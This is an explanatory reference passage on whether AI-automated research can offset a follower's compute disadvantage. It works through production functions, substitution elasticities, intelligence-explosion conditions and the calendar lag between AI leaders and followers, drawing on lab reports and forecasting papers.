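# Can automated research overcome a compute disadvantage in AI?

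## What is a follower's compute share, and why might it decide who leads?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States or DeepSeek in China, do their research with labor and compute. Labor includes people who think of improvements, write code and interpret results, and increasingly AI systems that do the same work. Compute is the computing power of AI chips, and developers differ a great deal in how much they have. The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one behind it. The follower's compute share, written s, is its compute divided by the leader's, so s = 1/5 means the follower has one fifth as much.

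As long as people did all the research, a follower with fewer chips could hope to compensate with talent. That hope is less certain when AI systems do research, because a developer can run as many copies of them as its chips allow. Some people expect this abundant labor to make chips matter less, while others expect chips to become nearly the only thing that matters.

### One stock of chips, four uses

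A developer divides its compute among four uses, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Final training runs, which can last three months or more, produce the models it releases. Experiments, often much smaller training runs, test whether an idea works before the developer uses it in a final run. AI researchers, meaning copies of the developer's own models that write code and run studies, need compute whenever they work. The fourth use is serving customers, such as answering their questions to a chatbot.

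Within research, experiments took most of the compute, at least until recently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final runs, and the other 90% into training that never directly shaped a public product. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies. These figures exclude compute used to serve customers. The cost of running AI researchers is less clear. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research chips running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues found no figure for the share itself, but they guess that the cost is still small compared with that of experiments and salaries.

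Chips can move between uses quickly, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. The company had restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after early signs that it might be dangerous in cyberattacks. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

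A follower that serves fewer customers than the leader can put a larger fraction of its chips into research, which raises its share of the compute that matters for progress above s. But it then earns less revenue with which to buy its next chips.

### Software level

Better algorithms and data can produce a more capable model from the same chips. The software level, written A, measures this effect. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so A doubles if a new method halves that compute. In their example, algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700.

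Capability then depends on the product A × T, where T is the compute in the training run. Ten times better software on the same chips gives the same capability as ten times the chips with the same software. A follower with s = 1/5 can therefore match the leader's best model if its software level is five times as high. Published estimates of how fast A grows range from threefold a year for the first and longest phase of training to tenfold a year for the whole process. At threefold growth, a fivefold improvement takes about a year and a half, during which the leader's software also improves.

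The product is an approximation that probably overstates the follower's position. Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found algorithmic progress of about 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 times a year at the largest scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, brings large gains at high compute and fairly small ones at low compute. The same idea can therefore help a developer less if it trains smaller models.

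### Millions of researchers, one set of chips

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much software progress automated labor could bring, starting with the size of the automated workforce. Some of its coauthors work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI's chips for running models can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

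The estimate assumes that AI systems match expert researchers, that they cost no more to run than today's, and that every chip now serving customers runs them instead. The estimated workforce is so large that it would still matter if the estimate were much too high. The workforce also grows without new chips, because each gain in efficiency lets the same hardware run more researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, on central estimates from past data, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. For simplicity, their calculation leaves out limits on compute and data.

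They do not discuss followers at this point, but by the same arithmetic, a developer with a fifth of OpenAI's chips would have four million researchers. If that many researchers could find software gains fast enough, a fivefold shortage of chips might look like a modest handicap.

The opposing view is that research depends on chips because ideas have to be tested. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote a scenario in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. To readers who thought this underestimated China, the group replied that "in the end, it all comes down to compute". It modeled a research effort with 1,000 times the usual talent, each AI worker as good as the best human researchers, and the same stock of chips. Progress sped up 25 times. The group allowed, for the sake of argument, that China might have two to four times as much human talent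 as America, but on that scale the advantage would make little difference. The 25-fold speedup is a model's estimate, and nobody has measured it.

The group also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labor. This is weaker support than it looks, because spending shares describe the present mix of chips and people. If a company buys its inputs sensibly, the shares indicate how much a little more of each would help, but they are a poor guide to what happens when labor grows a thousandfold.

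Anthropic takes the same side in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls on chip exports to China. It argues that algorithmic improvements are "both a function and a multiplier of compute ...", since more compute allows more experiments and more experiments turn up more improvements. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that such controls would hold back, which is a reason to judge the argument separately from its source. The company is less definite in *When AI builds itself*, which says that in a fully automated future the pace of AI development would depend on how much compute is available, "or" on how fast the systems discover efficiencies in training and running models. That leaves open the question in dispute, which is whether finding efficiencies faster can make up for having less compute.

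Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this point mixed. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether experiments must grow this way. The answer depends on how easily labor replaces compute in research, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

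Automated researchers run on chips, so a follower with less compute can run fewer of them as well as fewer experiments. Today a country short of chips can compensate by training more engineers, but extra people won't make up for the shortage once AI systems do the work.

The shortage of labor may be worse than s suggests, because the follower's researchers will also be less capable if it trains them with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues write the effective number of AI researchers as K × C^γ, where K is the compute that runs them, C is their capability, and γ measures how far quality makes up for quantity. With the values they collect, 1% more training compute has the same effect as 1% to 2% more researchers. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute for running models, a fifth for training them and the same software level would have between 1/24 and 1/115 of the leader's effective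 automated labor. The authors warn that their value for γ is out of date and combines two unrelated studies, so the range is rough. It also applies only if the follower has no access to the leader's models, by theft or otherwise.

### Measuring a lead

A lead can mean a gap in software, models or time, and these measures can give very different impressions of the same contest. If a follower at s = 1/5 has the same software level as the leader, and both put the same fraction of their chips into their best model, the leader has no software lead, but its total capability inputs, A × T, are 5 times the follower's.

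The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so it depends on how fast the leader has been moving. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If software also triples each year, A × T grows 12- to 15-fold, and at a ratio of 5 the leader passed the follower's present position seven or eight months ago. If the stock of chips stops growing on both sides and only software advances, the same ratio becomes a lag of about 18 months. If automated research then makes software progress ten times faster, the lag shrinks to under eight weeks, though the follower's model is as far behind as before.

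This matters for reading forecasts, which are usually given in months. Anthropic puts American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thinks that tighter policy might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. If progress became ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in six months as now takes five years.

The value of s also depends on whether the race is between countries or individual projects. The AI Futures Project estimated that the US had about 75% of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, which gives s = 1/5 between the countries. But no laboratory can use all of a country's chips. In the group's scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, so s between those two projects is between 1/2 and 2/3. This smaller gap is how the group arrives at a lag of only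 three to six months despite the fivefold gap between countries.

A company can own more compute than its AI lab gets. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third of the world's AI compute, but their AI labs get substantially less, partly because Google's cloud business needs so much of it.

### How much of the research AI does in late 2026

What follows comes almost entirely from the laboratories' own accounts. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

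Anthropic reports that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Writing code is only part of research, and in September the company published a broader index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that grades research work from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work with full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

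OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own, measured by how long the agents ran rather than how much they got done. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output.

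It is much less clear how much all this speeds up progress. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research employees how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times, though the company suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each point of improvement on a standard index of AI capability has lately raised research productivity by about 9%, short of the roughly 15% needed for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

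Anthropic has also estimated that, to double the overall pace of progress, its staff would need a speedup roughly ten times larger than the one it observes, or something like 40-fold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, questions both numbers. Its guess is that people working five times faster would already double the pace, and it reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring them to work about eight times faster.

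## When does adding research labor stop helping without more compute?

The share of research that consists of waiting for chips determines whether researchers must become five times or forty times more productive to double the pace of progress. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output of any combination of inputs. Here the inputs are research compute, K, which runs experiments, and labor, L. The output, F(K, L), is effective research effort. Doubling both inputs doubles F. The dispute is about how much F rises when only labor grows.

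### The production function

Most of the people in this debate use the same formula. Raise each input to a power ρ, take a weighted average of the results, and undo the power:

F(K, L) = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute, and ρ measures how well labor and compute replace each other. Many economists prefer to report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution because it assumes that σ is the same at every ratio.

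Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ is positive) and complements when σ is below 1 (ρ is negative). When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w), so 1% more labor adds (1 − w)% to research effort however much labor there already is.

The ceiling comes from the negative exponent. If ρ = −1, then L^ρ is 1/L, so a thousandfold increase in labor shrinks the labor term to a thousandth of its size. The compute term doesn't change, so F can never exceed K × w^(1/ρ), however much labor is added. A team with chips for ten experiments a week can use more researchers to choose those experiments more carefully, catch bugs before runs start and stop failed runs early. If σ is below 1, these gains have a finite total, and once a developer has nearly exhausted them, its research is compute-bound. If σ is 1 or more, adding labor can increase speed without limit.

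### How high the ceiling is

The answer depends on how far σ is below 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, works out the consequences with the two weights set equal and F treated as the speed of software progress. The table extends that calculation, showing research speed as a multiple of today's with the stock of chips unchanged.

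| ρ | σ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

With ten times the labor, the bottom four rows are hard to tell apart, so a laboratory that had just increased its labor tenfold would have trouble judging from its own progress whether it faced a ceiling of 6 or no ceiling.

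The amount of labor needed to approach the ceiling varies even more with σ than the ceiling's height does. At σ = 0.71, 17 times the labor brings research to half its maximum speed. At 0.83 it takes about 14,000 times the labor, and at 0.91 about 280 billion times. The 20 million automated researchers that OpenAI could in principle run would be thousands of times its human staff. That many would bring research close to the ceiling if σ were 0.71, but the ceiling would be out of reach in practice if σ were 0.91.

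These figures hold for speed only if speed is proportional to effort. If researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, the ceilings are lower. The usual way to allow for this is to raise F to a power λ, the parallelization exponent. If quadrupling the inputs only doubles the speed, λ is 0.5. At λ = 0.5, an effort ceiling of 32 becomes a speed ceiling of 5.7, and an effort ceiling of 5.7 becomes a speed ceiling of 2.4.

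The assumption of equal weights matters as much as σ does. For a developer that divides its spending sensibly between compute and labor, w is roughly compute's share of research spending. The AI Futures Project's figure for OpenAI, six times as much spending on compute as on labor, would put w at 6/7. The ceiling would then fall from 5.7 to 1.5 at σ = 0.71, and from 32 to 2.2 at σ = 0.83. The spending figure may overstate compute's weight in research, since OpenAI also needs chips to serve customers.

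Guesses about today's speedups imply values for labor's weight and σ. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, guessed that a developer's overall research speed would double once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. With equal weights, the formula gives 4 times at σ = 1 and about 5 times at σ = 0.71. Redwood Research also guessed 5 times. Anthropic's estimate of around 40 times requires either a labor weight of only about a fifth or a σ so low that the ceiling is barely above 2.

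### When software progress runs away

Since better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers, who then improve the software further, the question is whether this loop can keep speeding up with no new chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which the software level A rises as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find. At φ = 1, a given research effort raises A by the same percentage whether A is low or high. Below 1, the percentage falls as A rises, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Labor is the sum of human researchers and AI researchers, and the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, since chips and people are fixed. Progress runs away if the growth rate of A keeps rising without limit.

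If σ is above 1, the growing AI workforce eventually accounts for nearly all of F, so F grows in proportion to A. The right-hand side then grows like A^(φ+λ), and progress runs away if φ + λ is more than 1. With λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.6, for example, the sum is 1.1, so progress runs away.

If σ is exactly 1, compute's weight w stays the same no matter how many researchers there are. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies F by 2^(1−w), which is less than 2, and the condition for runaway progress becomes φ + (1 − w)λ > 1. With equal weights, the left side is 0.85 in the example, so progress continues but does not become runaway.

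If σ is below 1, F reaches its ceiling and F^λ stops growing, so runaway progress requires φ > 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a team of human researchers of constant size could then set off runaway progress without AI. Some of their estimates of σ from laboratory data are above 1 and others are below.

These conditions describe the long run, and they make the border at σ = 1 look sharper than it would be in practice. Just below the border, the ceiling is so far off that software could accelerate through many doublings before it mattered. How long the acceleration lasts depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the software level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the equation above, r equals λ/(1 − φ), or 1.25 in the example. With equal weights and σ below 1, progress accelerates only while r is greater than 1 + L^|ρ|, where L is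 labor as a multiple of its starting level.

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that runaway software progress is unlikely because research probably needs both thought and experimental data. Epoch knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch wrote that this value would already be enough to make a runaway "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency", but did not spell out the steps. Forethought reconstructed the argument as a speed limit of about 6, but could not tell where the tenfold figure came from.

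The inequality above comes close to reproducing Epoch's conclusion. At σ = 0.71, r must exceed 2 for acceleration to start and 3.5 for it to continue through a tenfold gain in software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published central estimates of r, which lie between 0.8 and 4. So if σ is the same in AI research as in factories, and the weights are equal, Epoch's conclusion holds for nearly all of these estimates. If automation supplied 1,000 times the labor from the first day, r would have to be about 17 for acceleration to start. Below that, research would jump to almost five times its old speed, then slow down as ideas became harder to find.

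The ceiling exists only if σ is below 1. Epoch says that it cannot rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, and calls the quality of its evidence low. It offers two other reasons to suspect a bottleneck. Among the software fields it studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. And although programmers have automated large parts of their work for decades, with code libraries and more recently with language models, science has not sped up dramatically. As Epoch concedes, the first fact shows at most that compute is useful, since it would also hold if labor could replace compute. The second concerns how well research tasks replace one another, which bears only indirectly on experiments. Forethought doubts that factories are a good guide to laboratories and puts ρ for AI research most likely between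 −0.2 and 0, a range in which the ceiling is at least 32.

### A thousand times the talent

The AI Futures Project argued that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would hardly help China, relying on an estimate that 1,000 times the talent would yield 25 times the progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the group's forecasters, reached the 25 in *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) without using a production function. They imagined AI researchers 30 times as numerous as a company's human staff and working 30 times as fast, or roughly 1,000 times the labor. They first estimated the gain from speed. A researcher who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60% of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since frontier research needs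 more compute than safety research, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is a speedup of about 7.

They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers, an estimate they reached by brainstorming what the extra researchers could do. They multiplied by 2.5 for quality, based on a survey of eight current and former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median guess was that a company staffed entirely with its best people would progress about six times faster than one staffed with its median people. Finally, they applied a large discount, which they described as wildly guessed, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The result was 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. Starting from a different survey, of five people, gave 24. Multiplying together the separate ways in which AI researchers could save compute gave 417, which they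 set aside as too high.

In terms of the production function, a 25-fold speedup from 1,000 times the labor indicates a loose bottleneck, although the group presents it as evidence of a tight one. With equal weights on labor and compute, a speedup that large requires σ above 0.9. At the manufacturing value of σ, the same workforce would give a speedup of about 5.

The inference from 1,000 times the labor to China's talent also fails as stated. If 1,000 times the labor makes research 25 times as fast, speed rises roughly as labor to the power 0.47, so two or four times the labor makes research 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast. The relevant comparison for China is with America's speed, not with the 25-fold speedup, and a developer that researches almost twice as fast as its rival has a substantial advantage. Diminishing returns weaken the inference further, because the first additions to a workforce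 speed up research more than later ones. Even at σ = 0.71, where unlimited labor gives less than a sixfold speedup, the first fourfold increase in labor makes research 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI's spending, which the group cites in support, doesn't resolve the discrepancy. If labor had a weight of only 1/7, four times the talent would speed research up by 1.2 times at σ = 1, but 1,000 times the talent would speed it up by only 2.7 times, so the figure of 25 would be far too high. The two pieces of evidence can both describe the same research process only if labor and compute are substitutes, in which case compute wouldn't be a bottleneck.

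A better argument for the group's conclusion is that once AI systems do the research, human researchers add to the total labor instead of multiplying it. If the AI workforce does the work of 1,000 human staffs, a country with four staffs has 1,004 staffs' worth of labor and a country with one has 1,001, a negligible difference of 0.3%. In this account, China's talent is unimportant because the AI workforce is so large, and the tightness of the compute bottleneck has little to do with it.

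Before that point, talent matters a good deal. With equal weights and σ = 1, a follower with a fifth of the leader's research compute and four times its human talent would work at about 90% of the leader's speed. Without the talent advantage, it would work at 45%. At σ = 0.71, the figures are 59% and 39%. So the argument that China's talent won't make up for its lack of compute depends on how much research work, if any, still requires people.

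### Work that only people can do

Research consists of many tasks, and AI systems will not learn all of them at once. Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, models this directly. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and people must do the rest. The tasks are complements, so that a surplus of finished code makes up only partly for a shortage of, say, good decisions about what to test. Even if the developer has unlimited chips to run AI researchers, its research capacity can't exceed

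H / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where H is its human research staff. In this formula σ measures how well one research task replaces another, a different quantity from the substitution between labor and experiments, though economists often take both from the same rough range.

The simplest case is σ = 0, where tasks cannot replace one another. If AI does 90% of the work, people can concentrate on the remaining 10% and give each part of it ten times as much attention, so research goes ten times as fast. This limit is known as Amdahl's law. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, which comes from a model of AI automation by Epoch, the ceiling is much higher because a developer can partly substitute abundant tasks for scarce ones. At 50% automation it is about 6 times the capacity of the human staff alone, and at 90% about 370 times. If we generously count as automated all of the 26% of Anthropic's research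 work that Claude led in August 2026, the ceiling would be about 2.2 times.

The formula does not include compute. While human-only tasks hold research back, extra chips for running AI researchers don't speed it up, and a follower has the same ceiling as the leader if its AI can do the same share of tasks and its people are equally good. Four times the human talent raises the ceiling fourfold. In this phase, China's researchers would matter more than the AI Futures Project allows. That advantage depends on the follower's models matching the leader's capabilities, which is hard with less compute for training, and on the follower having enough experiments to keep its researchers busy. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, so chips set a separate ceiling, and the lower of the two applies.

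The human ceiling might rise fast. To measure how quickly α grows, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. He calculates from the spread of completion times in METR's test suite that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that was still human. At σ = 0.61, that raises the ceiling roughly tenfold, and the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The weakness is the sample of 96 software and research tasks, which people completed under timed conditions. Work without a clear end point, such as choosing a research program for the coming year, might take much longer to automate.

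Raising the ceiling set by human-only tasks is not enough for runaway progress. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute to run as before, the developer spreads the same chips over more kinds of work and gains no additional researchers. If AI needs less compute but learns no new tasks, the human-only tasks limit progress. Tadepalli therefore requires two returns to exceed 1. The first is the number of times the AI workforce doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, and the second is the same measure for the human ceiling. He estimates them at 1.07 and 3.45. When he drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, though he says this share is not a probability. The compute needed to run AI researchers was the tighter constraint in 80% of the draws. This is a problem for a developer with few chips, which needs to run more researchers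 on each one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the reasoning behind Amdahl's law in this setting. Suppose coding experiments took half of researchers' time and AI did not speed it up. The law seems to cap the speedup at two. But if the AI chose experiments that were each five times as informative, progress would be five times faster even if coding took just as long. This argument is sound as far as it goes, because the cap limits only the gains from saving time, not those from better decisions. It also applies to the compute ceiling, since a better choice of experiments gets more out of each chip. But it fails if only people can choose experiments well. Tadepalli counts superhuman judgment only as cheaper labor on one task, and acknowledges that this excludes an explosion driven by such judgment.

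The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives judgment a much larger role than the group's earlier forecast, which produced the 25-fold figure and which it replaced. It treats coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, as separate abilities. It puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, in significant part because the forecasters expect less of a speedup before that point. After coding is automated, further improvements in it matter less and less because experiment compute runs short. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, the acceleration usually comes from taste alone, with each improvement in taste leading to the next one sooner. One of the forecasters, Lifland, thinks the model may still understate the speed of that stage, because a developer with abundant labor could move to kinds of research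 that need fewer chips.

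## How large a lead does a given compute ratio produce once research is automated?

Once AI systems do all the research, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute has a fifth of the experiments and, if its software is equally good, a fifth of the researchers. To find how far behind that leaves it, start again from the equation that Whitfill and Wu published for a single developer, now with β in place of 1 − φ:

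dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

The larger β is, the faster ideas become harder to find, and r = λ/β. Once research is fully automated, labor no longer includes people and becomes L = A × M, where M is the compute that runs AI researchers.

The comparison below is this reference's own calculation using Whitfill and Wu's equation; they did not compare two developers themselves. The calculation assumes that the leader and follower have equally good research methods (the same θ, β and λ), divide their chips among uses in the same proportions, and copy nothing from each other.

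### Speed at equal software

F has constant returns, so halving both inputs halves research effort. When the two developers have equal software, the follower's research effort is s times the leader's, and its software improves s^λ times as fast. With λ = 0.5, a follower with half the leader's compute improves its software at 71% of the leader's speed, and one with a fifth does so at 45%. With λ = 1, the figures are 50% and 20%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, matters when the developers have different ratios of labor to research compute. It has no effect here because those ratios are the same when their software is equal.

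The same holds at every software level, so the follower reaches each level the leader reached, but more slowly. If neither developer adds chips, the follower takes s^(−λ) times as long as the leader to make the same progress. At s = 1/5 and λ = 0.5, the follower needs 27 months for what took the leader 12.

σ determines how much a software advantage is worth. A follower with half the leader's chips but software twice as good can run as many AI researchers as the leader, with half the compute for experiments. If research is compute-bound, the extra researchers add nothing, and the follower's research effort is still half the leader's. If σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weights, its effort is 71% of the leader's. If labor can fully replace experiments, their efforts are equal. Even then, the follower's software improves by a smaller percentage each month, because it has already used up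 more of the easy ideas.

Two of the assumptions could easily fail. A follower with a better research process has a higher θ. To make up for having fewer chips, its θ must be s^(−λ) times the leader's. At s = 1/5 and λ = 0.5 that is 2.2 times, which looks far more attainable than a fivefold gain. Better judgment about which experiments to run would raise θ, but once research is automated, that judgment comes from the follower's models, which it trains with fewer chips.

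The second weak assumption is that the follower's AI researchers are as good as the leader's. If their quality depends on training compute, the figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected give a follower at s = 1/5 between 1/24 and 1/115 of the leader's effective labor. Where labor can fully replace experiments, the follower's speed at λ = 0.5 would be between 9% and 20% of the leader's, compared with 45% if their researchers were equally good. In compute-bound research, the weaker workforce would make no difference.

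### How far behind in time

So far neither developer has added chips. In practice both do, and the follower soon has as many as the leader had some time ago. Constant returns make the effect easy to work out. As long as research compute and the compute that runs AI researchers grow together, the equation reduces to

dA/dt = h(A) × K^λ

where h(A) collects everything that depends only on the software level, including the influence of σ. Both developers have the same h. A developer's software level therefore depends only on where it started and on the total of K^λ it has accumulated since.

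If compute grows at a constant rate g, most of that total comes from recent months. The follower's total today is about what the leader's was when the leader had as many chips as the follower has now. The calendar lag is therefore about ln(1/s)/g, which is one doubling time of compute for each halving of the follower's compute share. If compute doubles every 7 months, a follower with half the leader's compute ends up 7 months behind, one with a fifth about 16 months, and one with an eighth 21 months.

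The follower's largest training run, like its software, matches the leader's from 7 or 16 months earlier, so the follower as a whole is a delayed copy of the leader. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calls this property the replay identity and uses it to study how an AI developer could slow down safely. In its model, more capable AI speeds up research, research speed rises with the square root of compute, and compute doubles every six months. If a developer would have needed half its compute to follow a path, it can follow the whole path a year later with an eighth, because its stock of chips has grown fourfold. These values are scenario assumptions, but the identity holds for any rate of growth. It also appears in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), where a follower that gains nothing from diffusion needs half the leader's compute to stay six months behind.

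In the AI Futures Project's scenario, s is between 1/2 and 2/3 for the two leading projects. The formula then gives a lag of four to seven months if compute doubles every 7 months. The lag in the scenario is three to six months. This rough agreement doesn't validate the formula or the scenario, but it means a lag of a few months between two such projects needs no special explanation.

The full lag takes time to develop. Suppose a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute is level with the leader when AI takes over the research, and compute doubles every 7 months. With λ = 0.5, the follower is 6 months behind after one year, 10 after two and more than 12 after three, and its lag eventually approaches 16 months. The difference between the actual and eventual lag halves every 14 months, which is the doubling time of compute divided by λ. A lower λ delays the eventual lag but doesn't change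 its size. So a follower that starts the period of automated research with a smaller lag than its compute would predict keeps some of that advantage for years.

This result requires the leader's and follower's compute to keep growing at the same rate. If the follower's compute grows more slowly, s keeps falling and the lag keeps rising. If compute stops growing for both, the lag also rises without limit, by about 0.55 months per month at s = 1/5 and λ = 0.5.

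### When research is compute-bound

A 16-month lag can mean a small or an enormous difference in software, depending on how fast software improves. If σ is below 1 and AI researchers are plentiful, F stays at its ceiling, which is proportional to K. The percentage growth of A is then proportional to K^λ / A^β. This growth is steady only if A^β rises in proportion to K^λ, which means A rises in proportion to K^r. The follower's software level therefore settles at s^r times the leader's.

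At r = 1, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute has a fifth of the leader's software level. Its training runs are also a fifth as large, so the leader's total capability inputs, A × T, are 25 times the follower's. The simplest comparisons assume equal software, so they give only a factor of 5 and understate the effect of having fewer chips.

No software head start lasts in this case. If the follower suddenly doubled its software level, it could run twice as many AI researchers but no more experiments. It would have used up more of the easy ideas without gaining any research effort, so it would progress more slowly than before until the software ratio returned to s^r. A leader with an unusually large advantage would also slow down until the ratio fell to s^r.

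Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, base their forecast on this case. They assume that software progress depends on experimental compute alone, an assumption they call contestable, and derive that software grows at r times the growth rate of compute. Since training compute grows too, the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR calls the time horizon, should grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, so would the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that AI will complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029.

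The evidence comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same training methods with different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with training compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for inefficient training. The paper does not treat this as decisive, since it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top. The test also concerns only training compute, so it could come out the same way if labor drove software progress.

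Their fitted slope implies that ten times the effective training compute, A × T, gives about 2.8 times the time horizon. With their r of 0.95, a follower at s = 1/5 would complete tasks about a quarter as long as the leader's. If the leader's models could do two days' work, the follower's could do half a day's.

More recent data fit the theory less well. The theory relied on a time horizon that had doubled every seven months since 2019, but Chan and colleagues note that the doubling time has shortened to about three months since 2024. If the growth rates of the time horizon and compute were strictly proportional, compute's growth rate would also have had to more than double. Otherwise, something else has sped up progress, such as new training methods or AI's own contribution to research.

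The s^r result also depends on what counts as an experiment. In a second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the input to research is the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run, meaning its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs. A follower with a fifth of the leader's research compute and training runs a fifth as large can run as many of these experiments as the leader. If their number were the only constraint, the follower's software would improve as fast as the leader's, and the gap in A × T would shrink towards 5. But the follower's experiments would be near-frontier only relative to its own training runs. Methods that work in these smaller runs may help less at the leader's scale, and if the follower tried to match the size of the leader's training runs, it could run only a fifth as many near-frontier experiments.

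### When a head start compounds

If σ is above 1 and AI researchers do nearly all the work, the percentage growth of A is proportional to A^(λ−β) × M^λ. If r is above 1, λ exceeds β, so better software makes further progress faster.

The calendar lag behaves exactly as before, since it depends on the accumulated K^λ, but the same lag now means a much larger difference in software. Suppose a follower has half the leader's compute, both start with the same software, neither adds chips, λ = 0.5 and r = 1.9. The leader's software initially doubles every 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use. After 20 months the follower is 6 months behind. The leader's software level is then 1.7 times the follower's if research is compute-bound, or 12 times if labor can replace experiments.

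For the follower to match the leader's growth rate, the advantage of better software must cancel the disadvantage of fewer chips. Let a be the follower's software level divided by the leader's. Equal growth requires a^(λ−β) × s^λ = 1, which gives

a = s^(−r/(r−1))

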